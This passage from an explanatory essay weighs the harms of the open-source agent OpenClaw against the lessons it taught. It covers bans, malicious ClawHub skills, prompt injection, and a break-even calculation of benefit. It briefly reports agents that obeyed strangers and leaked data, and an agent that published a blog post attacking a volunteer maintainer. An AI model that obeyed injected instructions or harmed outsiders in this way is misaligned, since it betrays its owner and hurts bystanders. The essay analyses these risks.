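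Other volunteers lost time. By Xiong and Zhang's count, OpenClaw's maintainers, most of whom have day jobs, received 11,211 new issues and 16,859 proposed code changes in March. That is about 900 a day, on top of the hundreds of security advisories they rejected. They had chosen to work on OpenClaw, unlike curl's maintainers, who also received many worthless reports. But curl's problem was already serious in January, when OpenClaw was only just becoming known, so people using other AI tools must have caused most of it.

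Experts also expected worse harm. SecurityScorecard's head of threat research thought somebody would surely try to turn exposed OpenClaw installations into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals use to attack others. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* reports that criminals were discussing how to use skills to build one. Neither company describes an actual botnet made this way, so this remains a possible harm.

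| Episode | Who bore it | Status | Had they chosen to run an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | Owners | Confirmed attacks, unknown number of victims | Yes |
| Yue's inbox | The owner | Her own account, with the extent unclear | Yes |
| Open installations | Owners and the people who wrote to them | Exposure | Only the owners |
| Moltbook database | Mostly people who had signed up | Exposure | Mostly |
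| Photographs on MoltMatch | A model | Confirmed by AFP | No |
| Blog post about Shambaugh | A volunteer maintainer | Confirmed | No |
| Botnets | Anyone online | Possible | No |

The confirmed cases involve a few bystanders. Perhaps few others were harmed, but nobody collects such cases systematically. An owner whose agent misbehaves can post on Reddit and get advice, but a stranger who receives an abusive message may not realize that an agent wrote it.

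### Bans and restrictions

On March 11, Chinese authorities told government agencies and state-run enterprises not to install OpenClaw on office devices. CyberDesserts, citing Bloomberg, reports that bank employees had to declare existing installations for a security review, and that the restrictions covered personal phones connected to company networks. Officials worried about data leaks and unauthorized deletion. At the same time, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidizing companies that built on OpenClaw.

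The restrictions on state bodies covered only a small part of the problem. About half of the 63,070 installations Censys found on March 31 were on servers rented from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and these probably belonged mostly to private developers and start-ups.

Some companies also banned OpenClaw from work computers, and Sophos added it to the programs its security software treats as potentially unwanted. McKerchar advised companies to block OpenClaw or allow it only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data, but warned that employees tend to ignore a ban if the company offers no alternative. Trend Micro cites a finding that one in five organizations already had OpenClaw running without approval from their technical staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing a product based on OpenClaw.

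A company ban protects the employer and its customers, but it doesn't help someone like Shambaugh, because the agent that attacked him belonged to a stranger. A safer default setting in OpenClaw would apply to more of the agents that can harm outsiders, including those whose owners never read a warning.

### Could tests have taught the same lessons?

Defenders of OpenClaw argue that it exposed risks that stay hidden in closed products. Steinberger goes further, writing that "Open is how we get to safe at all." Trend Micro compared OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and concluded that OpenClaw had introduced no new kinds of risk, since either agent could leak data or be manipulated through prompt injection. If so, OpenClaw's failures were also a warning to users of closed agents.

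Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it was good that hobbyists were trying such agents first, because everyone would learn a lot before companies adopted them (Goldman, 2026, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*). But the unapproved installations that Trend Micro mentions suggest that many companies had the agents on their systems before those lessons were learned.

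Two products can also share a type of risk without being equally dangerous. Trend Micro notes that ChatGPT Agent asks its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and refuses to make bank transfers. If its owner allows it, OpenClaw can do both without asking. The same weakness will therefore tend to harm more people through OpenClaw, even if the lesson is the same.

Critics can reply that controlled tests would have done less harm. *Agents of Chaos* used simulated personal data, as Tangermann describes in *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, so no real person's secrets were at stake. Within two weeks, its agents had obeyed strangers and leaked information. Greshake's team had demonstrated an attack by email in 2023, using mock tools.

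The reply is strongest for ClawHub. Koi's researchers had already seen attackers use the same methods on sites for sharing browser extensions and code packages, and Koc and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant that found weak vetting. ClawHub did provide new data on how scanners perform, but another wave of stolen passwords wasn't necessary to show that an open marketplace attracts thieves.

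That argument is weaker in Yue's case. She had run a controlled test, and the agent passed it. A better test would have used thousands of emails, but only someone who suspected that length mattered would have thought to run it. The designers of von Hippel's circuit-board machine could likewise have tried yellow boards if they had known color mattered. Real use does reveal failures that testers don't think to look for.

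Researchers also need an agent to test, and OpenClaw was free to download and modify. But it could have had the sandbox on and stricter checks on new skills from the start, and experts could still have turned these protections off for their experiments.

### A break-even calculation

A simple sum can show what this disagreement depends on. Suppose a lesson prevents h units of harm a month once labs adopt it. The project makes it available d months sooner than it would otherwise have come, and there is a probability p that labs adopt it because of the project. The expected benefit is

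p × d × h

In an invented example where p is 0.3, d is 6 months and h is 100 units a month, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 6 × 100 = 180 units. By this measure, the project does more good than harm if it causes less than 180 units of harm to outsiders while the lesson emerges.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions, which in these examples are also invented:

| Assumption | p | d | h | Expected benefit |
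|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.3 | 6 | 100 | 180 |
| Labs would rarely learn from the project | 0.05 | 6 | 100 | 30 |
| Controlled tests would find the problem a month later | 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| The lab's product has ten times as many users | 0.3 | 6 | 1,000 | 1,800 |

The argument about controlled tests mainly concerns d, because if tests would soon have revealed the same problem, the project saved little time, however useful the lesson was. The evidence suggests that p is low for OpenClaw, since most of the labs' comparable safeguards either came before it or have no known link to it. But h could be very large. A lab's agent may eventually reach far more people than OpenClaw does, so even a small chance of improving it could be worth a lot.

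If outsiders suffer 240 units of harm, and d and h stay as in the original example, the project breaks even only when p reaches 240 ÷ 600, or 0.4. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real project, and it isn't obvious how many units to assign to a stolen photograph or a ruined reputation.

The sum excludes harm that would have happened anyway. Without OpenClaw, some of its owners would have run another agent, and the thieves on ClawHub would probably have kept attacking other marketplaces. If outsiders suffered 200 units of harm and 80 would have occurred regardless, the project is responsible for 120. In the original example, that would make the project a net benefit, whereas counting all 200 would make it a net harm.

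The lessons benefit a lab's future customers and give the lab a safer product to sell, but they do nothing for the model whose photographs appeared on MoltMatch. OpenClaw's license disclaims liability, so a person harmed by an agent has to seek redress from the agent's owner, if they can find out who that is.

Consent is even harder to quantify. The patients who built an artificial pancreas took most of the risk themselves. An OpenClaw owner who connects an email account accepts a risk for everyone who has ever emailed that account, and those people have no chance to refuse. Many might agree if asked, especially if the agent ran in a sandbox and needed approval to send anything, but a benefit of 180 units to other people doesn't show that those correspondents would agree.
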